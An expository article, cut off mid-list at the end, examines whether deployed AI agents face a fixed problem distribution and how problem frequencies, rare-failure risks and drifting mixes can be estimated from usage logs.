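# Whether deployed AI agents face a fixed distribution of problems, and what happens when they do not

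## The assumption of a fixed problem distribution

A deployed AI agent is a program that people use for real work and that takes several steps on its own to complete a task they give it. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on text to produce text. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent made by Cursor, a company that sells a code editor. A programmer types a request, and the agent, Composer 2, opens a file, runs a command, or searches the code or the web. It reads what comes back and keeps choosing actions until the task is finished, then takes the next request. It usually produces a set of changes to the program's files, though people also use it to answer questions, write plans and monitor long-running jobs.

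Over months, a deployed agent receives a long stream of problems. Much of the theory of problem-solving agents, and much of the practice of training and testing them, assumes that these problems come from a fixed distribution. Under this assumption, the next request is as likely to be a bug fix in December as in June, and anyone can estimate that probability by counting past requests. The assumption is often left unstated. Whether it holds for deployed agents is an empirical question, which consists of several smaller questions that need different evidence.

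### Terms

A problem class is a group of problems counted together, such as "fix a bug" or "summarise a contract". The analyst chooses the classes, and sorting problems into them is always somewhat imprecise. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) used a language model to sort about 14,000 messages that developers had sent to a coding agent in JetBrains editors into 16 classes. When they had three different models label 100 of the sessions, pairs of models agreed on about 76% of the labels on average. The measured share of a class therefore depends somewhat on who does the sorting, even when the problems themselves stay the same.

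The problem mix at time t, written p_t, is the list of class probabilities for problem number t. If an agent's problems fall into three classes, p_t might be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), meaning a 50% chance of a bug fix, a 30% chance of a new feature, and a 20% chance of anything else. The mix is coarser than the full problem distribution, which gives a probability to every individual problem. For example, a one-line typo and a memory fault that takes a week to find both count as bug fixes in the mix.

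The relative frequency of a class is the number of past problems in it divided by the total number of past problems counted. If 90 of 200 logged problems were bug fixes, their relative frequency is 0.45. The probability of a bug fix is a property of the process that produces the problems, so it could well be 0.5 even though the frequency in the log is 0.45.

Problems are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each is a separate draw from one fixed distribution, like rolls of the same die. If half of all problems are bug fixes and the draws are i.i.d., two bug fixes in a row have probability 0.25 anywhere in the stream. Stationarity is a weaker condition, which requires only that the stream's probabilities, including those of sequences, do not change over time. Suppose bug fixes and feature requests each have probability 0.5, but every problem has a 90% chance of belonging to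 the same class as the one before it. Two bug fixes in a row then have probability 0.45 at any date, so the stream is stationary but not independent. A constant p_t is a still weaker condition, because it does not constrain the probabilities of sequences. If problems came independently until June and in long runs afterwards, each class could keep a probability of 0.5 throughout, but the stream would not be stationary.

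Total variation distance measures how far apart two mixes are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the figures from Slinko and colleagues, 54.7% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a public test of coding agents, are new features, 39.1% are bug fixes, and 6.2% fall into other classes. Among the JetBrains messages, the shares are 18.9%, 25.9% and 55.2%. The differences are 35.8, 13.2 and 49.0 percentage points, and half their sum is 49 points, so the distance is 0.49. The distance also equals the largest difference between the two mixes' probabilities for any set of classes. Here that set is features and fixes, which together make up 93.8% of the test and 44.8% of the messages. Splitting the other classes out separately could increase the distance, but to no more than about 0.55.

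### Two claims in one

The assumption of a fixed problem distribution combines two claims. The first is that the distribution of problems, p_t, is the same at every time t. The second is that the relative frequencies of past problems are close to p_t. The two claims are easy to confuse because both hold when problems are drawn i.i.d. and the log of past problems is long enough.

Even if the mix of problems is constant, counting past problems can fail to estimate it, because the draws may depend on each other. Suppose a vendor will sell an agent to exactly one customer, either a law firm or a software company, with even odds. Before the sale, every problem the agent will receive has a 50% chance of being legal work, so p_t is constant. After a thousand problems, the log is either all legal work or contains none. The thousand problems amount to a single draw, so counting more of them doesn't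 help the vendor forecast the next customer's problems. Someone who knows which customer bought the agent would use a different probability, and counting would reveal that one. Counting also fails when the log is short or leaves out some kinds of request.

Counting past requests can also work when the mix changes slowly. If the share of bug fixes rises from 50% to 51% over a year, and the agent handles thousands of requests a day, last month's log gives a good estimate of today's share.

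### Explicit statements in the 1990s

In the 1990s, researchers who wanted programs to solve problems faster with experience explicitly assumed a fixed problem distribution. *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions* (Tadepalli and Natarajan, 1996) starts from programs that can in theory solve every solvable problem by brute-force search, but far too slowly. One example is symbolic integration, where a table of integrals and the rules for applying it contain everything students need to know, but students still have to practise.

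The learner practices on examples from a teacher. The teacher picks any distribution over problems and a method of solving them. Each time the learner requests an example, a procedure draws a fresh problem at random from that distribution and returns it with the teacher's solution. The learner has to succeed on "any stationary problem distribution unknown to the learner".

The learner succeeds if it produces an approximately correct problem solver. For a new problem drawn from the teacher's distribution, the probability that the teacher can solve it and the solver gives a different solution must be at most ε, an error rate the user sets in advance. Since an unlucky sample can mislead any learner, the learner only has to meet this bound with probability at least 1 − δ. The solver must also run in time polynomial in the size of the problem and a few other quantities.

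If the learner chooses among N fast candidate solvers and outputs one that agrees with every example, (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. For about a million candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is roughly 370 examples.

A guarantee that covers every distribution still requires the later problems to come from the same distribution as the examples. The learner never estimates that distribution, but each failure counts toward ε in proportion to how often its problem comes up. A solver that fails on an entire class of problems with a 3% share can therefore still meet a 5% target. Once that class grows to 30%, the guarantee no longer applies.

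Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, had put the distribution into the score itself. Their system, COMPOSER, improves a planner, which is a program that searches for a sequence of steps to a goal. It does so by adding rules about which options to skip or prefer. They score a planner by the time it takes on each possible problem, weighted by the probability of that problem:

utility(planner) = − Σ cost(planner, problem) × Pr(problem)

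A planner that takes 2 seconds on class A and 10 seconds on class B scores −4.4 when 70% of problems come from A, which beats the −6 scored by a planner that takes 6 seconds on everything. When only 40% come from A, the first planner scores −6.8 and loses, so we can't say which planner is better without specifying the mix of problems.

COMPOSER has no access to the true probabilities, so it averages the time a rule would save over successive training problems, assuming that these are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It adopts the rule once the average is clearly above zero. For the same average, doubling the spread of a rule's savings quadruples the number of problems needed. Gratch and DeJong trained the system on 100 problems and tested it on 100 more from the same distribution, eight times in each of three artificial domains. COMPOSER did better than four rival methods in all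 three domains, in one of them by adopting no rules. One rival, PRODIGY/EBL, estimated part of a rule's value from a single example and ignored interactions between rules, and it could end up with a planner ten times slower than the original. Careful averaging clearly worked well in these tests, but the experimenters had fixed the distribution themselves.

The assumption is harder to justify outside such a setting. In *An Analysis of Learning to Plan as a Search Problem*, Gratch and DeJong (1992) conceded that the distribution of future problems is frequently unavailable, and called estimating it from training examples the natural approach. Estimating it this way requires both claims to hold.

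*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) includes the environment in the definition of an optimal agent. A program is bounded-optimal if it has the highest expected utility of all the programs a given machine can run, across a given set of environments with given probabilities. The best chess program, for example, is defined only for a particular computer and a particular population of opponents.

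Russell and Subramanian's worked example is a mail sorter that must read the postcode on one letter before the next arrives. After each letter, the environment resets to a state drawn from a "stationary probability distribution". Because of the reset, they can treat each letter as a separate decision, and a program with higher expected utility on one letter also has higher expected utility over the whole run. The reset also prevents the sorter's action from affecting which letter comes next, which is an extra condition beyond a fixed distribution.

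In simulation, a well-chosen sequence of quick and slow neural networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% at six letters a minute. How well a strategy works depends on how the letters arrive. For example, the rule of picking a network that finishes in time for 90% of letters did poorly when letters came fast but nearly matched the best single network when they came slowly. The learning method estimates each network's accuracy from past letters but takes the distribution of arrival times as known.

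### Tacit uses today

Builders of current agents seldom state the assumption, but their methods rely on it to different degrees. Cursor trained Composer 2 by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good solutions. The company built a "problem distribution that reflects the most common use cases" for this training, although it gave harder problems a larger share late in the process. Cursor also reports that the types of task in its internal test have shifted between versions, as developers handed over more long-running commands, experiment monitoring and data analysis. It updates the test regularly for this reason. In effect, the company treats the mix of problems as steady enough for only one round of training.

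Retraining can be much more frequent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe releasing a version of the model to users, turning their reactions into rewards, and shipping a retrained version as often as every five hours. The mix of problems then has to stay constant for hours rather than months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes similar training for a router, the component that decides which of several models handles a query. At launch, OpenAI trained it continuously on signals such as users switching models. Frequent retraining still requires the mix to stay constant over the shorter period, and the recent log to be a fair sample of what comes next.

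Other routers go longer without updating. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys many that learn from historical performance data. One of these, PORT, sets its routing weights once, from the first part of the query stream, and keeps them even if later queries differ. Another system, POLAR+, decides which small add-on modules to keep in fast memory. It has a proven bound on its regret, meaning its total loss minus that of a stated comparison strategy on the same problems. Moslem and Kelleher note that the proof explicitly assumes a stationary workload.

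Reusing stored solutions depends on problems recurring. In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) turn the plan from each successfully finished task into a template by removing names and numbers. When a new request matches a stored keyword, a small, cheap model fills in the template. Otherwise, a large model plans from scratch. Across five sets of tasks, this cut costs by about 50% on average and kept about 97% of the accuracy achieved by always using the large model. Many task descriptions in GAIA, a very mixed collection of assistant tasks, are so specific that they rarely recur, and there were fewer matches when the agent made its first plan. Costs on GAIA still fell by 76%, so recurrence between requests was probably not the only source of the saving.

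A test set's average score is weighted by its own mix of problems, so reading the score as a forecast for users assumes that they have the same mix. The distance of 0.49 between SWE-Bench Pro and the JetBrains messages shows how wrong that assumption can be. Slinko and colleagues also ran their classifier on three public collections of coding sessions and got visibly different results for each, with one collection full of requests to run commands. Because the collections come from different products and different kinds of user, the results show that one product's mix is a poor stand-in for another's, but not that mixes change over time. Slinko and colleagues recommend that benchmarks state which users they are meant to represent and the date of measurement. Some test makers already warn against generalizing from their tasks. For example, *SQBench* (2026), a set of 220 workplace tasks for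 agents, includes a warning that its tasks are not a statistically representative sample of deployments.

### Related problems and independent draws

*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2002) contains an early doubt about whether problems are independent. It describes a search method that reuses programs it found for earlier tasks. One objection to such reuse comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which state roughly that no search method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Schmidhuber replied that the theorems concern i.i.d. draws from a uniform distribution, in which every problem is equally likely, whereas successive real problems "tend to be closely related".

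Strictly, this is an argument only against a uniform distribution, since a fixed distribution that favours a few kinds of problem would also produce related problems, even if every draw were independent. But Schmidhuber's examples go beyond non-uniformity. Teachers set increasingly hard tasks with similar solutions, and in optimisation the next task is often just to beat the best solution so far, so it depends on what the solver has already done. He offered these as general observations, without measurements.

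In the theoretical paper *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) contrast ordinary learning, which captures the statistics of past data in the hope that future data will follow them, with learning the shared structure that helps an agent solve new tasks quickly. They study tasks whose solutions a program can check. A solver with unlimited time would always succeed at these tasks, so learning only saves time. Old data can speed up a new task that shares structure with earlier ones, even if nothing quite like it has come up before. However, the paper's upper limit on the possible speed-up assumes that the new task comes from the same process as the training data.

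Usage logs give some direct evidence about the order in which problems arrive. In the JetBrains sessions, a developer who opens with a feature request often goes on to a question about existing code, then a planning step, then a request for review. Slinko and colleagues record these transitions separately because a count of message classes doesn't capture them. They also built artificial sessions, varying only how many questions to include and where to put them. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the real sessions, the match in transitions ranged from 63.3 to 68.8, while the match in class shares stayed at 81.5. Two streams can therefore have nearly the same mix of problems in a different order. Because messages within a session are not independent, the 14,000 messages from 4,782 sessions probably estimate the mix less precisely than 14,000 independent draws would.

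## Estimating problem frequencies by counting past problems

### A constant mix and independent draws

Counting is most reliable when the mix of problems is constant and each problem is drawn independently from it. By the law of large numbers, the chance that a class's relative frequency differs from its probability by more than any fixed margin then shrinks to zero as the log grows.

A short calculation gives the speed. Score a problem 1 if it belongs to the class and 0 if it doesn't. If the class has probability p, each score has variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent scores add up, so the average of n scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the gap between frequency and probability:

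standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a class makes up 30% of problems, its share estimated from a log of 1,000 problems has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the estimate would fall between 27.2% and 32.8% for about 95% of such logs. Halving the error takes four times as many problems. Rare classes need much longer logs, because the error relative to the share is usually what matters for them. Estimating a share to within about 10% of its true value takes roughly 100 occurrences of the class, which would require about a million problems if the class has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

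For a mix of k classes, the total variation distance between the counted mix and the true one is half the sum of the errors for each class. This sum is expected to be largest when the classes are equally common, and even then the expected distance is at most ½√(k/n). With 20 classes and 1,000 problems, that is 0.07. Theorists usually drop the constant and give the error as order √(k/n). Mazzetto (2024) notes in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* that this order is tight, which means that no estimation method beats it on every mix.

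### Classes that have not come up yet

A class of problems with probability 1 in 10,000 has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of not appearing in a log of 1,000 independent problems. When it doesn't appear, its relative frequency in the log is zero. The absolute error is only 0.0001, which hardly matters for dividing up a training budget but matters a great deal if the rare class is, say, a request that leads the agent to delete a customer's backups.

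Longer logs include rarer classes of problems, but they are still likely to miss even rarer ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a new OpenAI model will misbehave by having it answer past ChatGPT conversations. They point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is again about 90%.

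Seeing no problems of a class still limits how common it can be. If the class has probability p, the chance of seeing n problems without it is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if a class is absent from n problems, its probability is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 problems the limit is 0.3%, which is still 30 times the probability of the class in the example. The same calculation is standard in drug safety, for side effects that no patient had in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the calculation as a regulatory requirement and cautions that a drug may still cause a side effect that was absent from its trial.

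The rule of three needs someone to name the class first. The Good–Turing estimate covers all unseen classes together, including ones that nobody has thought of. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. It estimates the probability that the next problem will belong to a class that is not yet in the log:

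unseen probability ≈ (number of classes with exactly one problem) / (number of problems)

This works because, if we remove one problem from the log, its class disappears only if that problem was its sole member. The share of such problems therefore measures how often a problem is new relative to the n − 1 others. We want the chance that the next problem is new relative to all n, which is slightly lower, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives 1/n as the rate at which this bias falls.

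Suppose an analyst sorts 1,000 problems into narrow classes, such as "turn a scanned bank statement into a spreadsheet", and finds 40 classes with a single problem each. By the rule of three, any particular class missing from the sample probably has a share below 0.3%, but the Good–Turing estimate of the missing classes' combined share is 40/1,000, or 4%.

The estimate from a single log can be off by more than its average bias. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. With n independent draws, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n), with probability at least 1 − γ. For γ = 5%, this bound is 16 percentage points for 1,000 problems and 1.6 points for 100,000. Actual errors are usually much smaller, since the guarantee covers every possible mix of problems, but an estimate of 4% from 1,000 problems still deserves some caution.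 A related version of the method corrects the estimated shares of classes that have appeared only a few times. According to *Besting Good–Turing*, plain relative frequencies work better in practice for common classes, and users have to choose the count at which to switch.

### Forecasting rare failures at deployment scale

Good–Turing estimates the probability of meeting something new, but not how badly the agent will do on it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast the worst queries in a deployment from a much smaller test. A language model picks its output at random, so a query that has only ever produced refusals may still have a small probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call the query's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful output, they can compute it directly from the probabilities the model assigns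 to each successive piece of text, without waiting for a failure.

They forecast Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest elicitation probability among n queries. They first convert each test query's elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points should often lie near a straight line, so they extend the line to rarer queries to get the forecast.

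Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above e^−16 (about one in nine million), and one in 1,000 has one above e^−8 (about one in 3,000). The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in rarity. If this pattern continues, the thresholds are e^−4 (1.8%) for one query in 10,000 and e^−2 (14%) for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably show no failures, but extrapolating from its elicitation probabilities would still predict a serious risk of failure among 100,000 queries.

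For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake here, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

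The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in these experiments, because each substance's queries were independent samples from one prompt. Jones and colleagues hope that historical queries represent future ones for many kinds of risk, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses for a model. They also did not try the method on deployments more than a thousand times larger than the test.

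The forecast can be wrong even when testing and deployment share a distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they split 2,300 prompts at random into 250 for testing and 2,050 for deployment, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

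Schwarzer and Niekum's explanation is that a rare kind of prompt can be missing from the test but present in deployment. They built such a case, with specially optimised attacks making up 0.32% of prompts. A test set of 44 prompts contains none of these attacks about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 contains at least one about 94% of the time. When the test contains no attacks, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. If those carry little information about the rare ones, a better forecasting method won't help, so Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrain the model to bring its worst scores closer to the line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Their result is fairly discouraging for someone who only has a log, because the test was a poor guide to the worst case even though the random split guaranteed that nothing had drifted.

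### Problems that arrive in bursts

Real problems often arrive in runs of similar ones. A programmer debugging one fault may send ten bug-fix requests in an afternoon, and one customer's script can send the same template thousands of times. Even if the long-run mix of problems is constant, a log of such runs gives a less precise estimate of it than the same number of independent problems would.

In the earlier stream of bug fixes and feature requests, each problem has a 90% chance of repeating the previous class, so neighbouring problems have a correlation ρ of 0.8. For a long log, this multiplies the variance of the relative frequency by (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 9. A thousand problems therefore estimate the mix only as precisely as 111 independent ones would, and the standard error rises from 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The law of large numbers still holds, because the correlation fades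 from 0.8 between neighbours to about 0.01 between problems 20 places apart.

The JetBrains log has 4,782 sessions, with an average of about three messages each. If all sessions were equally long and each contained only one class, the log would be as informative as 4,782 independent messages, and the true standard errors would be 1.7 times those calculated by treating every message as independent. Developers do switch between classes within a session, which probably makes the increase smaller. But sessions vary in length and one developer may contribute many of them, which would make it larger.

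Dependence between successive problems distorts Good–Turing estimates more than plain counts. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that the Good–Turing estimate's bias may never disappear when neighbouring items in a sequence depend strongly on each other. Suppose there are vastly more classes than problems in the log, all equally common in the long run, and each problem has a 90% chance of repeating the previous problem's class. Most problems then fall in runs of the same class, and only about 1% are the sole members of their class. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore about 1%, although the unseen classes have a long-run share close to 100%. Even the chance that the next problem belongs to an unseen class is 10%, about ten times the estimate. An analyst could reduce this error by counting each session or run as one item, if the log records where they begin and end.

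### Frequencies that never reach the probability

In some streams, such as that of the agent with a single buyer, the correlation doesn't fade. Suppose a single coin toss permanently sets the share of an agent's problems that are coding problems, at 90% for heads and 10% for tails. Before the toss, every future problem has a 50% chance of being a coding problem (half of 90% plus half of 10%). The process is also stationary. For example, the probability that two problems are both coding problems is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, whatever their dates and however far apart they are.

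So the mix is constant, but as the log grows, the relative frequency of coding problems approaches either 90% or 10%, never 50%. A stationary process is called ergodic if, in practically every run, the long-run frequency of each pattern equals its probability. The bursty stream is ergodic because a long enough run includes both classes in the right proportions. The coin-toss stream isn't, because each run reflects only one outcome of the toss. The ergodic theorem, a generalisation of the law of large numbers, guarantees that frequencies in any stationary process converge, but they are guaranteed to converge to the probability only if the process is ergodic.

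This matters little for the agent's own future work. After three coding problems in a row, the odds that the coin landed heads are already 729 to 1, and the right forecast for the next problem is very close to a 90% chance of coding. Counting past problems also converges to 90%, a little more slowly.

This matters to the vendor because it has other customers. Suppose it has 20 customers, each with their own coin toss and a log of 1,000 problems, and it uses the combined log to estimate the coding share for a future customer. The standard error is about 9 points because the log contains only 20 tosses. With 20,000 independent draws, it would be 0.35 points.

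The agent also has reason to keep some doubt, because it can't confirm from any log that the result of the toss will hold for ever, as the example assumes. A log that contains only one toss provides no evidence about how often new tosses happen, so an agent can't learn by counting past problems how likely its owner is to sell it to another company.

### How the choice of classes affects the count

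All of these numbers depend on how the analyst divides problems into classes. A thousand problems are plenty for most purposes if the only classes are "coding" and "everything else", but if there are hundreds of narrow classes, many will have one problem or none. The shares of broad classes are easy to estimate, but a developer may not learn much from them about what the agent will have to do.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured the effect on data from wearable motion sensors. They extended the idea behind Good–Turing to estimate the total probability of classes with fewer than some minimum number of examples. They first sorted 1,533 five-second recordings from two people into 14 classes, one for each activity, such as walking. Splitting these by sensor tilt gave 44 classes, and splitting again by movement intensity gave 78. Each split increased the share of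 the data in classes below the minimum. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability was in classes with fewer than five examples.

The percentage itself is weak evidence. Successive recordings overlapped by half, so they were far from independent. Pal and colleagues also used relative frequencies as probabilities, which gives every unseen class a probability of zero. But the direction of the effect follows from arithmetic, since splitting a class can only lower the counts. For the same reason, a statement such as "the log covers 99% of what users ask for" means very little without the list of classes it is based on.

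When there are many classes, the error can be smaller than √(k/n). Mazzetto uses a more precise measure, in which a class with probability p adds p if p is below 1/n and √(p/n) otherwise. Suppose 20 equally common classes make up 99% of problems and 9,980 rare ones share the remaining 1%. For 1,000 problems, √(k/n) is 3.2, which is useless because a total variation distance can't exceed 1. Mazzetto's measure gives 0.15, nearly all of it from the 20 common classes.

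Mistakes in sorting are harder to deal with, because more data won't remove them. For example, a classifier might catch 80% of the problems in a class and wrongly add 5% of all other problems to it. If the true share is 5%, the measured share will approach 8.75% as the log grows. If the true share then doubles to 10%, the measured share rises only to 12.5%. An analyst who knows the two error rates can correct for them, which is one reason to check a sample of the labels by hand.

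### Counting when the mix drifts

When the mix of problems changes over time, older problems may no longer reflect the current mix. The natural response is to count only the last r problems, called the window. A longer window provides more problems to count but includes more outdated ones. The calculation below assumes that problems are still drawn independently, each from the mix at its own date.

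Let p_T be the mix today, and let Δ_r be the largest total variation distance between p_T and any of the mixes behind the last r problems. The counted mix differs from today's for two reasons. It differs from the average mix over the window because of chance, by an amount of order √(k/r). That average in turn differs from today's mix by at most Δ_r, since no mix in the window is further away than that. Distances along a path add up to at least the direct distance, so

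error ≤ √(k/r) + Δ_r

with constants left out of the first term. The first term is the statistical error, which falls as the window gets longer. The second is the drift error, which can only stay the same or rise.

The best window depends on how Δ_r grows. A common assumption, which goes back to Peter Bartlett's 1992 paper *Learning with a slowly changing distribution*, is that the mix moves by at most Δ from one problem to the next. The drift error is then at most about rΔ. The error bound √(k/r) + rΔ is smallest with a window of (k/(4Δ²))^(1/3) problems, where it is about 1.9 × (kΔ)^(1/3).

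For 20 classes and Δ = 0.00001, the terms are:

| Window (problems) | Statistical error | Drift error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.447 | 0.001 | 0.448 |
| 1,000 | 0.141 | 0.010 | 0.151 |
| 3,700 | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.100 | 0.145 |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | 1.000 | above 1 |

With a drift of 0.00001 per problem, the best window is about 3,700 problems, which gives a bound of about 0.11. If the mix were constant, a log of 100,000 problems would give a bound of 0.014. Even this small drift moves the mix by 0.3 in a month if the agent handles 1,000 problems a day and the drift keeps going in one direction.

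With a constant mix, the error goes to zero as the log grows, but when the mix drifts, the error has a floor of order (kΔ)^(1/3) that keeping older records doesn't lower. Because of the cube root, halving the floor requires drift that is eight times slower. More traffic is one way to slow the drift per problem. If the mix changes at a fixed daily rate, an agent that gets eight times as many problems a day has an eighth of the drift between one problem and the next, which halves the floor.

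Limiting only the size of each step is pessimistic, because it allows every step to move the mix in the same direction. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift*, give an example in which the steps don't do this. A share of 1 − Δ of the mix stays fixed, and only the remaining Δ moves between classes at each step. The mix is never more than Δ away from any earlier one, so the whole log stays useful. With the numbers above, the bound for 100,000 problems would be 0.014, the same as with no drift. In an intermediate case, the mix wanders back and forth, and its distance from today's mix grows with the square root of the number of problems. The drift error for 100,000 problems is then 0.003 and the bound is 0.017. The choice of window therefore depends on whether the steps add up as well as on their size.

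No cleverer use of the log avoids the trade-off in the worst case. Mazzetto and Upfal proved that for any method, and any sufficiently small drift limits without abrupt jumps, some sequence of mixes stays within those limits and gives the method an expected error of at least a constant times

minimum over r of (√(k/r) + Δ_r)

An example with two classes shows why. Suppose coding problems made up 50% of the total until 1,000 problems ago, and their share has since risen or fallen by one percentage point. An estimate from the last 1,000 problems has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the older problems contain no information about the direction of the change, so any method will often guess the direction wrong. The result does not rule out better estimates from methods that use information beyond the drift limits, such as the fact that the mix follows the school year.

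### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

In practice, the agent doesn't know Δ. It can't measure the drift at each step, because each day's or minute's mix has produced only a few problems, and in the theory just one. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives an algorithm that chooses how many recent problems to use without knowing the drift. It starts with a window of one problem and compares the last r problems with the last 2r. If the two give similar results, it doubles the window. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the mix must have changed, and the algorithm stops. Its error is within a constant factor of what the best window would give, apart from a very slowly growing term. To estimate a mix, however, the algorithm needs the number of classes to be known and fixed, which is awkward for an agent that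 keeps getting new kinds of request.

Mazzetto's 2024 algorithm removes this requirement by estimating the statistical error from the log itself. For a window of r problems, it adds up the square roots of the relative frequencies and divides by √r. It then adds a safety margin of 3√(ln(c(log²r + 1)/δ)/r), where δ is the acceptable probability of failure and c is about 13. The total, written ξ_r, is an upper limit on the statistical error. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

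1. Start a list of acceptable windows that contains only the window of one problem.
2. Try windows of 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the length of the log. Skip any window whose ξ is not smaller than that of every window on the list.
3. Compare the mix in the new window, of size s, with the mix in each window on the list, of size r. If any of these distances is at least 3ξ_r + ξ_s, stop and return the mix from the largest window on the list.
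4. Otherwise add the new window to the list and continue. If the log runs out, return the mix from the largest window on the list.

The algorithm doesn't need to measure the drift, because either result of the comparison is enough to decide whether to continue. If the new window agrees with all the earlier ones, its error is at most five times the bound for any of them, so it is safe to continue. If it disagrees with the window of size r, chance can't account for the whole gap, and the drift error of the new window must be at least ξ_r. Every longer window includes the same outdated problems, and none can have a bound less than half that of the window of size r, so the algorithm loses little by stopping. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final error matches the lower bound up to constants and slowly growing logarithmic factors.

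Those constants can be large. Suppose a log has 100,000 problems in 20 classes, δ is 5%, and the mix moves steadily in one direction by 0.00001 per problem. With the thresholds from Mazzetto's proof, the windows never differ by enough to stop the search, so the algorithm returns the last 65,536 problems. The average mix over that window is about 0.33 away from today's, three times the bound for the best window. The algorithm does choose a shorter window after a drastic change. If 20 new classes had replaced the old ones 10,000 problems ago, it would return the last 16,384 problems, 39% of which would predate the change. Using the method on a real log would probably require tightening the thresholds by simulation. It would also require handling bursts, because the proof assumes independent problems and a long run of one class can look like drift.

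Simpler trackers lack this guarantee but are easier to run. For example, a moving average might keep 99% of its estimate of a class's share after each problem and add 1 percentage point if the problem belongs to that class. When the share jumps, this tracker closes half the gap after about 70 problems, but its estimate of a steady 30% share fluctuates by about 3.2 points. If it keeps 99.9% and adds 0.1 points instead, the fluctuation falls to about 1 point, but closing half the gap takes about 700 problems. *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (Madani, 2024) describes a method that gives each class its own rate of adjustment, which can rise after a change and fall again later, and uses short queues of recent counts to detect changes quickly. The method can also track classes that have never appeared before. It aims only for rough estimates of shares above about 0.1% or 1%,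 which is enough for many decisions. Madani found that it did well in a range of situations when tested on artificial streams, text and the commands that Unix users typed as their daily tasks changed.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used conversations from a long period of ChatGPT traffic, which gives broad coverage and evens out seasonal swings. They later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that. When they used WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent traffic, their predictions for three GPT-5-series models were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. WildChat's users also differ from ChatGPT's, so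 the age of the conversations accounts for only part of the difference.

Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, mostly because the simulated setting, including the tools the model could use, didn't match the real one. With a perfect match, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the choice of conversations wasn't the main source of error. The forecasts were for rates of misbehaviour rather than shares of problem classes, and they covered successive models released within months of each other. Over that period, at least, past conversations were a reasonable guide to the next model's traffic.

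## What a fixed problem mix allows and what a changed mix costs

### Putting effort where the problems are

Developers like a fixed problem mix because it lets them focus their limited effort on the most common problems. If 60% of an agent's requests are bug fixes and 1% are translations, making each bug fix a second faster saves 60 times as much total time as making each translation a second faster.

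Koganti, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Programming*, take this idea further by having a language model study sample problems and write a program for solving similar ones. They begin with a theory of how much time a designer can save by knowing the distribution. It covers a set of programs that all give correct answers, so only their running times differ. The designer knows a family of distributions that the problems might come from. Koganti and colleagues define three costs, each of which is the average time per problem under whichever distribution in the family makes it highest:

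- C_0 is the cost when the designer has to choose one solver for the whole family, without further information.
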